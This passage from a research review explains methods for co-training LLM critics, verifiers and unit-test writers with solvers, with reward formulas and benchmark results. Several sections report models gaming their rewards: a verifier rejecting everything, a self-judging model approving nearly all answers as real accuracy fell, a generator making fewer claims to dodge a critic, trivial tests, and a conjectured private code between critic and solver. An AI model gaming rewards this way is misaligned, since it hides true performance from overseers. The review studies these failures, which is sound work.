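2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques of one or two suggestions each.
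3. The solver starts the task again eight times, each time with a different critique added to the instructions.
4. The solver's reward is the score of each new attempt, and the critic's reward depends on how far that score improved on the first.
5. GRPO compares the eight results and updates both models.

With s₀ as the first score and s₁ as the new one, the critic's reward is

ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) ÷ (1 − s₁ + 0.1))

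Li and colleagues wanted the critic to keep looking for small flaws in attempts that were already good, so an improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 earns a reward of 0.29, while one from 0.1 to 0.15 earns only 0.05.

As with the earlier rewards, though, every critique in a group shares the same first score, so GRPO cancels it out. The logarithm's actual effect is to stretch the differences between high scores within a group. Suppose three critiques lead to scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The gap between the last two makes up 20% of the range in plain scores and 39% after taking logarithms. This seemed to help. When the reward was a plain difference instead, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 90.0 to 86.7 on WebShop and from 82.9 to 78.6 on SciWorld (the science experiments in ScienceWorld).

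On tasks that can only succeed or fail, such as ALFWorld's, the logarithm has no effect, so each critique gets the same advantage as the attempt that followed it. If the solver succeeds despite a poor critique, training reinforces both the critique and the attempt.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's final scores. DeepSearch consists of questions that take several searches to answer.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
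|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

ECHO took 11% to 25% more time than GRPO, which seems reasonable for these gains. The frozen critic was worse than no critic on ALFWorld and SciWorld, and Li and colleagues attribute this to staleness. But their frozen critic appears to be the untrained starting model, which scored only 7.8 on average when it attempted the tasks itself, so it may never have been a good critic. The comparison supports training the critic, but it doesn't show how quickly a good critic goes stale. Freezing a trained critic partway through would be a better test of that.

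Some evidence suggests that the critic adapted. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the critiques by precision. On WebShop, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. One would expect this if the solver's remaining errors became subtler, though practice alone might also make a critic more precise.

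### Critiques against plain retries

Li and colleagues also checked whether the solver benefited from the critiques or just from trying again. At three stages of training, the solver made eight new attempts with critiques and eight without. The figures are average changes in score from the first attempt.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, plain retries | +0.81 | +0.59 | +0.23 |
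| WebShop, with critiques | +6.54 | +5.42 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld, plain retries | +0.32 | +0.43 | +0.34 |
| SciWorld, with critiques | +2.82 | +3.65 | +3.78 |

The critiques clearly helped, even late in training, when a critic that had not kept up with the solver should have had little left to offer. But plain retries were bound to show almost no improvement, because the average of eight new attempts should score about the same as the first attempt. Comparing the critiques with the best of the eight would be a harder test.

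The critic also saw the official score, which it often wouldn't have in actual use. ECHO updates the solver only on attempts made with a critique, so part of the late gap could come from the solver having had less practice working without one.

### Alternating rounds for writing tasks

For writing, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes three rounds of training that alternate between the critic and the solver. In each round, the critic first trained with TAISCORE on 2,000 prompts while the current solver was frozen. The solver then trained by DPO on 2,000 pairs, each containing a first attempt and a preferred revision made with the updated critic's help. The single-stage version also used 6,000 prompts and 6,000 pairs in total, but trained each model only once.

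Alternating between training the critic and training the solver raised the solver's WritingBench score from 75.96 to 76.72 when it answered in one attempt without the critic. The gain was small, but the other five measures also improved. By majority vote, the three student readers preferred the co-trained solver's answers on 36 of 50 prompts and the single-stage solver's on 5, with 8 ties.

The critic's adaptation may not be the whole reason. In later rounds, the solver also trains on first attempts and revisions from an improved version of itself, so its training data is fresher. Each DPO update also measures drift from the latest solver rather than the original, which lets the solver move further overall. To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues would have needed to train the solver for three rounds with a critic that stopped learning after the first.

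### RL Tango: a generator and its verifier

Some researchers train the solver together with a verifier whose text the solver never reads. The main example is *RL Tango* (2025), which used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator (the solver) and Qwen2.5-7B, initially weaker at mathematics, as the verifier. The verifier judged every step of a solution and then the solution as a whole.

The generator received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. It also received 1/K for each of its K steps that the verifier approved, and lost 1/K for each step the verifier rejected. With GRPO, the weight on the step rewards fell from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, so that exploiting the verifier's mistakes would add less to the generator's reward.

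The verifier earned a reward of 1 if its final verdict matched the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. It got one update for every three generator updates.

The verifier had to write a judgment on each step before its final verdict, but nobody labeled the individual steps. Reinforcement learning made the whole text more likely when the verdict was right. Careful checking of the steps tends to produce right verdicts, so the step judgments should improve too. They apparently did, since the trained verifier averaged 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

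Most of the generator's early solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to earn reward by rejecting everything. The team fixed this by giving more weight to whichever were rarer, correct or incorrect solutions.

After 200 generator updates, the generator averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 37.0% with GRPO alone. On four benchmarks outside mathematics, its average rose from 57.6% to 61.1%. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 10% to 20%, although that is only three more problems out of 30. The generator needed 60 updates to match what GRPO alone reached in 200, but the reduction in compute is smaller than the reduction in updates because the verifier has to check every solution.

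In a simpler experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the generator had to join the last letters of a list of words. The generator ended up less accurate with a frozen verifier than with no verifier, much like ECHO's solver on SciWorld. When the generator was frozen instead, the verifier soon stopped improving.

The verifier helps the generator, but its reward depends only on the verdict and format, not on whether the generator improves.

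In one of the printed examples, the verifier reaches the right verdict but gives a wrong explanation. The problem asks how many integers n make √((log n² − (log n)²) ÷ (log n − 3)) a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The generator answered 1,000. The verifier correctly rejected the solution, but its explanation gave a count of 899. The true answer is 901, as the explanation left out 1 and 100, which both make the expression zero. The verdict earns full marks, yet a solver that followed the explanation would still get the problem wrong.

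### RLAC: a critic rewarded for finding failures

ECHO's critic does well when the solver does well, whereas *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets the critic against the solver, or generator. The critic names one likely flaw in an output, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that a program will mishandle. An external validator then checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

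This critic is not rewarded when the generator succeeds, so training does not encourage it to leak the answer. Training also does not encourage it to explain how to fix mistakes, and the generator never receives its output.

The share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks. Programming improved less, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average over nine tests rising from 55.1% to 56.6%.

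Wu and colleagues also tried a critic that didn't learn. In programming, the share of its test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. Some decline is expected, because an improving generator makes fewer errors. But the trained critic's share stayed above 39%, even though its generator ended up slightly better, scoring 93.3% on HumanEval (a set of short programming problems) against 92.1% for the other generator. This is better evidence of staleness than ECHO's result with a frozen critic, because it tracks the same critic over time.

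The biography task showed how a generator can beat a static critic without becoming more informative. Qwen3-4B averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography after training with the static critic, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 after training with the trained critic. It made fewer claims, so the static critic had less to attack. Its share of correct facts was slightly higher than with the trained critic (82.5% against 81.7%), so judging by that share alone would favor the static critic.

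The validator also has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones, the generator's share of correct facts fell slightly below the untrained model's.

### When should the solver listen?

A solver that trains with a critic has to learn how to respond to criticism, and it may learn to ignore it. *PAG* cites an example from the work on SCoRe, where simple reinforcement learning over two attempts produced a model whose second attempt barely differed from its first.

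The solver may instead follow the critic too readily. In ECHO, the solver addressed the issue the critic raised in about 75% of WebShop retries early in training and 95% late in training. This is good when the critic is right, but ECHO never tests the solver with misleading critiques.

ReCrit, the method that Xu and colleagues used on science questions, trains this choice directly. It gives each of the four possible outcomes its own reward:

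| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

In ReCrit, spoiling a right answer earns 1.6 less reward than keeping it, and fixing a wrong answer earns 1.1 more than leaving it wrong. Suppose that changing a right answer always spoils it and changing a wrong one fixes it half the time. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, the solver should change its answer whenever its estimated chance of being right is below 33%. ReCrit's rewards lower that threshold to 26%, so they favor keeping an answer somewhat more.

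The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's averages over three science benchmarks, with corrections and regressions as shares of all questions.

| | Corrections | Regressions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| ReCrit's training | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| With a separate model to settle the final answer | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

Training nearly tripled the corrections and reduced the regressions, both of which the rewards encourage. The last row, the main result, adds an extra model that reads the exchange and chooses the final answer. This model adds many corrections but also nearly triples the regressions, which rise from 3.6% to 9.8% of the answers that were right at first, above the 5.9% before any training.

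ReCrit chose its stock feedback at random, so the feedback's tone was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The model could learn to ignore the feedback and recheck its own work, which is a different skill from weighing a trained critic's specific argument.

### Private conventions

A frozen solver's interpretation of critiques stays fixed, but if both models are trained together, they could develop their own meanings for phrases. For instance, "check the ending" might become a signal to switch to a different algorithm. The critic would earn the same reward as for an honest explanation, because the reward depends only on the solver's result.

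The idea that a critic and solver trained together develop a private code is conjecture. No such code was reported in these experiments, and there is some evidence against one. When Wang and colleagues had their trained 9-billion-parameter model write advice for seven other models, all seven improved, by 16.8 to 32.3 points. That would be hard to explain if the advice were in a code that only its original partner could use. Kim and colleagues found that critics trained for two other solvers still helped Qwen3-8B, though less than its own critic did, which looks more like ordinary specialization than a private code. A direct test would be to have another model paraphrase the critiques before the solver reads them. If the benefit disappeared, the solver would have been responding to the wording rather than the meaning.

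### Reliance on the critic

Researchers have observed fairly mild reliance on advice. The solver that Wang and colleagues trained with advice completed 85.1% of tasks when it received advice and 65.0% when it didn't, so it depended on advice for its best results. But a solver trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no advice, completed 62.8%, so training with advice didn't make the solver worse on its own.

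One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues also had the solver attempt every training task without new advice, and included those attempts in its updates. ECHO has no such safeguard. Li and colleagues don't say whether the critic was available in their final tests, so it's unclear how well their solver works without it.

### Drift when a learned judge scores both

The most serious failure researchers have observed came from a single network that scored its own answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. The model's reward was its own judgment of whether each answer met a checklist of requirements. The reward rose because the model learned to approve nearly every answer, while its score on IFEval, which checks such instructions by fixed rules, fell from 73.9%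 to 55.1% in 400 steps.

When the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, the solver neither improved nor collapsed, scoring 73.8% after 200 steps. This suggests that the changing judge caused the collapse. Dash and colleagues stabilized the shared network by training it on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers, and by penalizing it for approving answers that had failed the checklist. It then reached 77.0%, still well below the 84.0% that a solver reached with gpt-oss-120b as a fixed judge, though the two runs differed in length.

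TAISCORE's co-training uses a separate, frozen judge, which can't become more lenient in this way. But the judge keeps its weaknesses, and both models could learn to exploit them. The critic might request whatever the judge overrates, and the solver might then learn to supply it without being asked. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation of training both models on one reward model, although the scores in their experiments came from each environment's official scoring rules.

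This kind of drift is still conjecture for a co-trained critic and solver, but it is plausible because a solver trained without a critic learned to fool gpt-oss-120b, the judge that TAISCORE uses. The student readers preferred the co-trained solver, which is mildly reassuring, but that solver was trained for only three short rounds.

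## How are code writers and test writers trained together?

In programming, a critique can take the form of a unit test, such as `second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3`. The version of the function that doesn't handle duplicates fails this test, and the failure shows which input caused the error and what the output should have been.

A test gives the solver an example but doesn't explain the bug or suggest a fix, so the solver has to work those out. But a test is unlikely to leak the solution, since a program that only hard-coded the test's answer would fail on other inputs. A test can also be reused on every program written for the same task, while a written critique usually fits a single attempt.

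A test can also be wrong. If the test writer overlooks the word "distinct" in the task, it may give 5 as the expected output for [5, 5, 3], and then the buggy program passes and the correct one fails. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* that when a test fails, the fault may lie in the test, the program, the environment that runs them, or someone's reading of the requirements.

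### CURE: two rewards from one table

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) introduced CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. CURE runs every program against all the generated tests and against known tests that come with the problem. It then calculates the rewards for programs and tests from the table of passes and failures.

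A program earns a point for each known test it passes. The generated tests don't affect this reward, so the code writer benefits from the test writer only through the weights they share.

The reward for tests comes from a common way of using them, which is to write several programs and choose the one that passes the most generated tests. Take one correct program, one wrong program and one generated test. Three probabilities matter:

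- p_u: the test is correct
- p₀₁: a wrong program passes a correct test
- p₀₀: a wrong program passes a wrong test

The derivation assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The correct program therefore gains a point on the wrong program when the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p₀₁). It loses a point when the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p₀₀. Otherwise they tie. The correct program's average lead per test is

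μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

If μ is positive, the chance that the correct program scores higher approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. With m independent tests, the chance is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8).

This guarantee is very loose. With invented values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three probabilities, μ is 0.39, and the guaranteed chance with 16 tests is only 26%. The actual chance would be above 99% if the tests were independent, but they often won't be, because a model that misreads a task is likely to repeat the mistake in many of its tests.

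### Why rewarding correct tests breeds trivial ones

Estimating μ from the table for a single test gives that test's reward. If all the correct programs pass the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose the model has written two correct versions of the second-largest function and two wrong ones. One wrong version doesn't account for duplicates, and the other returns the second-smallest distinct value. The table compares CURE's reward with a simpler reward that equals 1 whenever all the correct programs pass.

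| Test | Correct programs | Forgets duplicates | Second-smallest | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] → 2 | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 0 |
| [4, 1, 3, 2] → 3 | pass | pass | fail | 1 | 1 |
| [5, 5, 3] → 3 | pass | fail | fail | 1 | 2 |
| [5, 5, 3] → 5 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | 0 | −2 |
| [1, 2, 3] → 1 (wrong) | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0 |

The simple reward is the same for each of the first three tests, and [1, 2, 3] is the safest to write because its answer is obvious. A test writer could earn full reward by writing only that test. CURE gives no reward for it because it can't tell any of the programs apart.

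CURE also treats the two wrong tests differently. After the first three tests, each correct program has three passes and the version that mishandles duplicates has two. The correct programs fail the fourth test and the faulty version passes it, so they tie at three. The fifth test is also wrong, but it doesn't affect the selection because every program fails it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B for 100 steps with each reward. With the simple reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones. CURE's reward improved these figures to 36.5% and 9.1%.

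CURE also relies on the known tests to decide which programs are correct. If no known test includes duplicates, the version that doesn't handle duplicates counts as correct, and [5, 5, 3] → 3 looks like a wrong test. The test writer then gets no reward, or even a penalty, for finding a bug that the known tests missed. And if none of the 16 programs is correct, the table can't show that a test is wrong.

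### What CURE gained

Training used 4,500 problems from CodeContests. The table shows results before and after training, averaged over five programming benchmarks. For the last column, the model wrote 16 programs and chose among them using 16 tests it had also written.

| Model | Correct tests | Correct programs, one attempt | Correct programs, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
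| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

The tests improved far more than either the programs or the model's ability to choose among them. For the 14-billion-parameter model, choosing the best of 16 programs added 9.4 points to the single-attempt score before training and 11.7 points after it. So only 2.3 of the 8.7 points gained in the last column came from better selection, and the rest came from better programs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, selection accounts for about half the gain. One likely reason selection improved less than the tests is that many of the wrong tests were like the fifth one above, and removing them doesn't affect which program is chosen.

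### UTRL: a contest judged by a reference program

In UTRL, which Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) present in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the code writer and test writer are separate models with opposing goals. Both start as Qwen3-4B. The test writer reads the task and writes a set of tests. A reference program, known to be correct, runs on each test, and only the tests it passes count as valid. The test writer's reward is a weighted sum of two parts:

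- the share of the code writer's programs that fail at least one valid test
- the number of valid tests divided by the number written, or by a set minimum if it wrote fewer than that

The minimum prevents the test writer from getting a full score on the second part with a single trivial test. The code writer then trains on the share of valid tests its programs pass.

CURE needs known tests but no reference program, and UTRL needs the reverse. Lee and colleagues argue that reference programs are easier to find in large numbers than known tests. A reference program also gives the right output for any input the test writer invents, so UTRL can reward a test for catching a bug that a fixed set of tests would miss.

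To compare test writers, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 32 programs for each of 945 competition problems and chose the program that passed the most generated tests.

| Who wrote the tests | Chosen program correct |
|---|---|
| No selection | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate known tests | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9% |
| Known tests | 20.3% |

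UTRL's small test writer beat GPT-4.1, but it closed only a little over half of the gap between no selection and selection with the known tests. Lee and colleagues also applied UTRL to Qwen2.5-7B, using the same amount of training data as CURE. Selecting programs with the resulting model's tests gave a correct program 14.1% of the time, compared with 9.7% for CURE's tests. Part of this difference may arise because UTRL trains a model to write a whole set of tests, while CURE trains it to write one at a time.

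In the first round, the test writer's valid tests rejected 62.6% of the code writer's programs. After the code writer trained against those tests, the rejection rate fell to 37.5%. Further training of the test writer raised it to 44.7%. A third round produced no notable gain.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems differ mainly in what they use to establish the truth, and in whether the test writer sees the program it is testing.

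| System | Needed for training | Does the test writer read the program? | What rewards the code writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Known tests | No | Known tests |
| UTRL | Reference program | No | Valid generated tests |
| Code-A1 | Reference program | Yes | Valid generated tests, old and new |
| TCS | Both | Yes | Known tests |
| ZeroCoder | Neither | No | Agreement with generated tests |

A test writer that reads the program can target its specific bugs. But in *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn that a single model in both roles could write trivial tests that its own program is sure to pass, so they train two models. When the test writer couldn't see the program, the 1.5-billion-parameter code writer's average over three benchmarks fell from 57.0% to 55.0%. Code-A1 also keeps using tests that earlier programs failed, so that old bugs don't return. With three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder,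 its code writers scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than models trained on known tests.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TCS (Test Cases Scaling), which trains the test writer for two goals in sequence, much as Critique-RL trains verdicts before usefulness. The test writer first receives a reward for any test that agrees with the reference program, and later only for tests that also make a particular wrong program fail. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that started with the second reward received almost no reward for many steps. Training with only the first reward led to trivial tests.

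Their results also show how much a few good tests help in choosing among programs. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved 28.6% of LiveCodeBench in one attempt, and 43.0% when it used its own tests to choose among 32 programs. Using only the public tests supplied with the problems gave 46.0%, and adding the model's tests raised this only to 46.2%. After TCS training, the model reached 48.8% with its own tests and 54.8% with both kinds.

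*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no known tests or reference programs. It runs eight programs against eight tests, finds a group of programs and tests that agree with each other, and treats those programs as correct. Every program would pass a test that contains only `assert True`, so a test also has to reject copies of a chosen program into which a tool has introduced small errors.

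Training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average on programming benchmarks from 34.7% to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on the rule for finding the group. With ten labeled problems to keep the rule calibrated, the average reached 42.2%. Removing the reward for rejecting altered copies lowered that to 35.3%. When Fan and colleagues trained the model only to write programs, with its own tests as the reward, the average fell below its starting score.

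### Do the tests lead to repairs?

These systems are a borderline case of training by usefulness. Unlike CTRL's critic, the test writer is rewarded mostly for separating right programs from wrong ones. This is a verdict reward, with the verdict given as an executable test. The solver never has to read the failing test and fix its program, so a test that exposes a bug in a confusing way gets the same reward as one that makes the bug obvious.

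The tests can also serve as a training reward for code writers. UTRL's code writer solved 15.3% of the 945 problems in one attempt, almost as many as a model trained on the known tests (15.9%) and more than one trained on tests by GPT-4o (under 12%). Qwen2.5-14B also did about as well when trained on tests from CURE's 4-billion-parameter test writer as when trained on known tests. But neither test writer was rewarded for how much a code writer improved.

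Prasad and colleagues measured repair directly in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025). Their method, UTGen, uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to write tests that a buggy program fails and whose expected outputs are correct. These goals conflict because inputs that trigger subtle bugs tend to have outputs that are hard to predict. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B fixed buggy programs from three collections.

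| Tests shown to the solver | HumanEval bugs | MBPP bugs | Harder MBPP bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Random | 62.0% | 33.5% | 13.5% |
| From a prompted model | 56.3% | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| From UTGen | 67.1% | 36.9% | 28.2% |

On the first two collections, almost any test helped, and random tests provided most of the gain. Aiming tests at the bug mattered much more on the harder collection, where random tests added only 2.3 points and UTGen's added 17. A reward for successful repairs might improve these results, but none of the systems in this section uses one.

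### When the test is wrong

A solver that changes a working program to pass a wrong test will break it. In *CoCoEvo*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested five existing repair methods with four models on 80 recent LeetCode problems, using tests the models wrote themselves. In 18 of the 20 combinations of method and model, the final program was correct less often than one picked at random from the model's first attempts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 69.0% with a random pick and between 47.5% and 63.5% with the repair methods.

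CoCoEvo improves programs and tests together without changing any weights. It prompts a model to combine and rewrite the better programs and to add tests for cases that the current ones miss. It keeps tests that the stronger programs tend to pass and that some programs still fail. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this raised accuracy from 44.0% to 55.8%. When Li, Yu and colleagues instead kept the tests that the most programs failed, accuracy fell to 37.0%, because faulty tests came to dominate the pool. The improvements apply only to the current problem, whereas a trained test writer can use what it has learned on the next one.

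During training, a reference program or known tests can filter out wrong tests, but this filter isn't available in actual use. Code-A1 replaces wrong expected outputs with the reference program's, so they never affect the code writer's training. After training, its best test writer was right only 36.8% of the time on a separate benchmark, up from 27.7% before. *ACE* (2026) avoids wrong expected outputs by having the model write only test inputs, though it still uses known tests in training.

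Shared misreadings are harder to detect because the wrong programs pass the wrong tests. Suppose five of ZeroCoder's eight programs and five of its eight tests are written as if the task didn't include the word "distinct", while the other three of each are correct. The larger group looks more reliable, so training would reward both the code writer and the test writer for the misreading. Fan and colleagues found that the programs their fixed rules selected sometimes became less accurate as training went on. Known tests and reference programs guard against this, but they depend on how whoever wrote them read the task. Liang and colleagues give the example of a sorting test that requires one order for items with equal keys when the task allows any.

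A test writer may also specialize in one code writer's mistakes. If the programs it trains against always mishandle duplicates, it can get full reward with lists of duplicates and never try a list with only one distinct value. *ATGen* (2025) addresses a related limit, the fixed difficulty of stored bugs, by having GPT-4o-mini keep writing harder ones, but the test writer still trains against only one code writer. Liang and colleagues recommend freezing the test writer and trying it on new tasks and on programs from other model families. CURE offers some evidence on other families. Its 4-billion-parameter test writer was trained on Qwen3-4B's programs, but its tests were better than GPT-4o-mini's own for choosing among GPT-4o-mini's programs, by 5.5 points on average. With GPT-4.1-mini, the advantage was only 1.8 points.

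## How do these critics compare with critics trained on human labels?

Researchers have trained critics on human labels for about as long as they have trained them on usefulness, but hardly anyone has compared the two directly. Human labels can be written critiques, ratings of critiques, or marks showing where a solution first goes wrong. Critics usually learn from written critiques by imitating them. Ratings can be used to train a reward model, which scores the critic's new critiques during reinforcement learning. Marks on wrong steps show only whether the critic found the error, so training on them uses a verdict reward.

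### CriticGPT: planting bugs, then rating critiques

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, the best-known critic trained on human labels. CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code, mostly Python, by quoting passages and commenting on each. OpenAI built it to help people evaluate ChatGPT's code rather than to help a solver revise.

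It is hard to rate critiques of a program without knowing what is wrong with the program. They therefore had contractors plant bugs first:

1. A contractor edits a program by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three tries.
3. The same contractor reads four critiques of the edited program, three by models and one based on their own description, and rates them from 1 to 7. The form asks whether a critique mentions the planted bug, misses serious problems, includes nitpicks or invents problems, and how good it is overall.
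4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and PPO trains the critic to score well with it.

The planted bug gives raters something definite to look for. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unedited programs did much worse in automated tests. The paper's token counts imply that the training data contained roughly 7,300 human-written bug descriptions.

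Reinforcement learning made the critic more cautious. On ChatGPT's natural mistakes, it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT did as a critic, but it could also miss more. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search at test time. The search repeatedly makes the critic quote another passage and comment on it, keeps the most promising versions, and finally picks from 28 candidates the critique with the highest value of

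reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has three comments and a score of 1.0, and another has six comments and a score of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per comment, the totals are 1.15 and 1.00, so the search picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the longer one. A higher bonus catches more bugs but also lets through more false or trivial complaints. Changing the bonus doesn't require retraining, though McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best.

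### Were its critiques better than people's?

Contractors compared critiques without knowing their source. For natural mistakes that a person had already spotted, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. For planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The people who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique, but they made fewer comments than the models, and some didn't know the library that a program used.

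The judges came from the same pool of contractors whose ratings had trained the reward model, so a high preference rate partly shows that the critic learned what these contractors like. The number of planted bugs found is a more reliable measure, and CriticGPT found many more than the human reviewers did. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to find as many as CriticGPT did even without the search. But ChatGPT also found more planted bugs than the reviewers, so part of CriticGPT's advantage over people came from the underlying model and not from the human labels.

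People's critiques still contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than either model's, and critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT's help fell in between. No solver used any of these critiques to revise its code, so the 63% can't be compared with CTRL's results.

### Shepherd: learning from people's corrections

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a critic by imitation alone, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 8,000 critiques, most of them from Stack Exchange and Reddit. Paid experts wrote 1,317 of the 8,000 at a quoted price of $8 each, or about $10,500 in total. Human judges rated Shepherd's critiques about as good as those of ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), preferring them 49.6% of the time. Shepherd gave very helpful suggestions more often than ChatGPT but also made more wrong verdicts.

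One of their methods for selecting forum comments kept those after which the author edited the answer, which is a kind of human signal of usefulness. An edit suggests that the author took the comment seriously, though it doesn't prove that the answer improved.

Imitation can also teach a critic to write corrections when there is little to correct. In one example, the answer to a question about frogs' diet was that they eat insects and other small invertebrates, and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. Shepherd called this inaccurate and claimed that some frogs are herbivores that eat mainly plants. Almost all adult frogs are carnivores, so the correction was less accurate than the answer.

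### DeepCritic: human marks and automatic marks

DeepCritic comes closer to comparing training signals. Yang and colleagues further trained two copies of a supervised 7-billion-parameter critic. One learned from 40,700 solutions in PRM800K, where people had marked each step as right or wrong. The other learned from 14,200 solutions that had been marked automatically. Both received a reward of 1 for naming the first wrong step, or for correctly finding none, and 0 otherwise.

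The automatic marks come from a program that cuts a solution off after each step and has Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct try several times to finish it. A step counts as the first error if every attempt fails from that step onward and more than half succeed from each earlier step. The researchers discarded wrong solutions that didn't fit this pattern. This method resembles a usefulness reward, but it scores the steps of a solution instead of critiques.

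The table shows F1 scores for locating errors. The average covers six test sets, including the two shown.

| Critic | MR-GSM8K (grade-school math) | ProcessBench, MATH part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 67.1 | 61.2 | 54.1 |
| With automatic marks | 77.2 | 65.9 | 63.5 |
| With human marks | 77.3 | 72.9 | 67.1 |

Training with automatic labels gave an improvement of 9.4 points, compared with 13.0 for human labels, but the automatic version had only about a third as many examples, so the result doesn't show that a human label is more useful than an automatic one. The gap was widest on MATH, which is also the source of PRM800K's problems, so the human-labeled version may have benefited from training on similar problems.

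Both versions relied on human labels in their shared supervised stage. A larger model wrote the critiques for that stage, and Yang and colleagues kept only those whose verdicts agreed with PRM800K's human marks. They tested only the human-marked version on revisions, so it is not known which version would have helped a solver more.

### RL4F against its own supervised critic

RL4F (Akyürek et al., 2023) is still the closest to a direct test of usefulness training against human critiques. It compared a critic that had only imitated human-written critiques with the same critic after usefulness training, on planning and summarization. The second critic had higher ROUGE scores on both tasks, but ROUGE was also its reward. BLEURT and BERTScore, which use neural networks to compare a text's meaning with a reference, are a fairer check because the critic didn't train on them. Higher scores are better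 on both, and BLEURT scores can be negative.

| Source of the critique | Plans, BLEURT | Plans, BERTScore | Summaries, BLEURT | Summaries, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised critic | −1.02 | 86.99 | 0.06 | 92.9 |
| RL4F critic | −0.92 | 87.23 | 0.10 | 93.6 |
| People | −0.69 | 89.56 | 0.22 | 94.2 |

RL4F scored better than the supervised critic on all four measures, so training for usefulness seems to have done more than increase word overlap. It closed between 9% and 54% of the gap between the supervised critic and human critiques. The human critiques are a demanding standard, at least for plans, because people wrote them to suggest a fix for the particular error.

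Akyürek and colleagues also varied the size of the planning critic from 60 million to 770 million parameters. RL4F improved with size, while the supervised critic showed no such trend. Perhaps 253 human critiques were too few to teach a larger model more, whereas the reward kept supplying new information.

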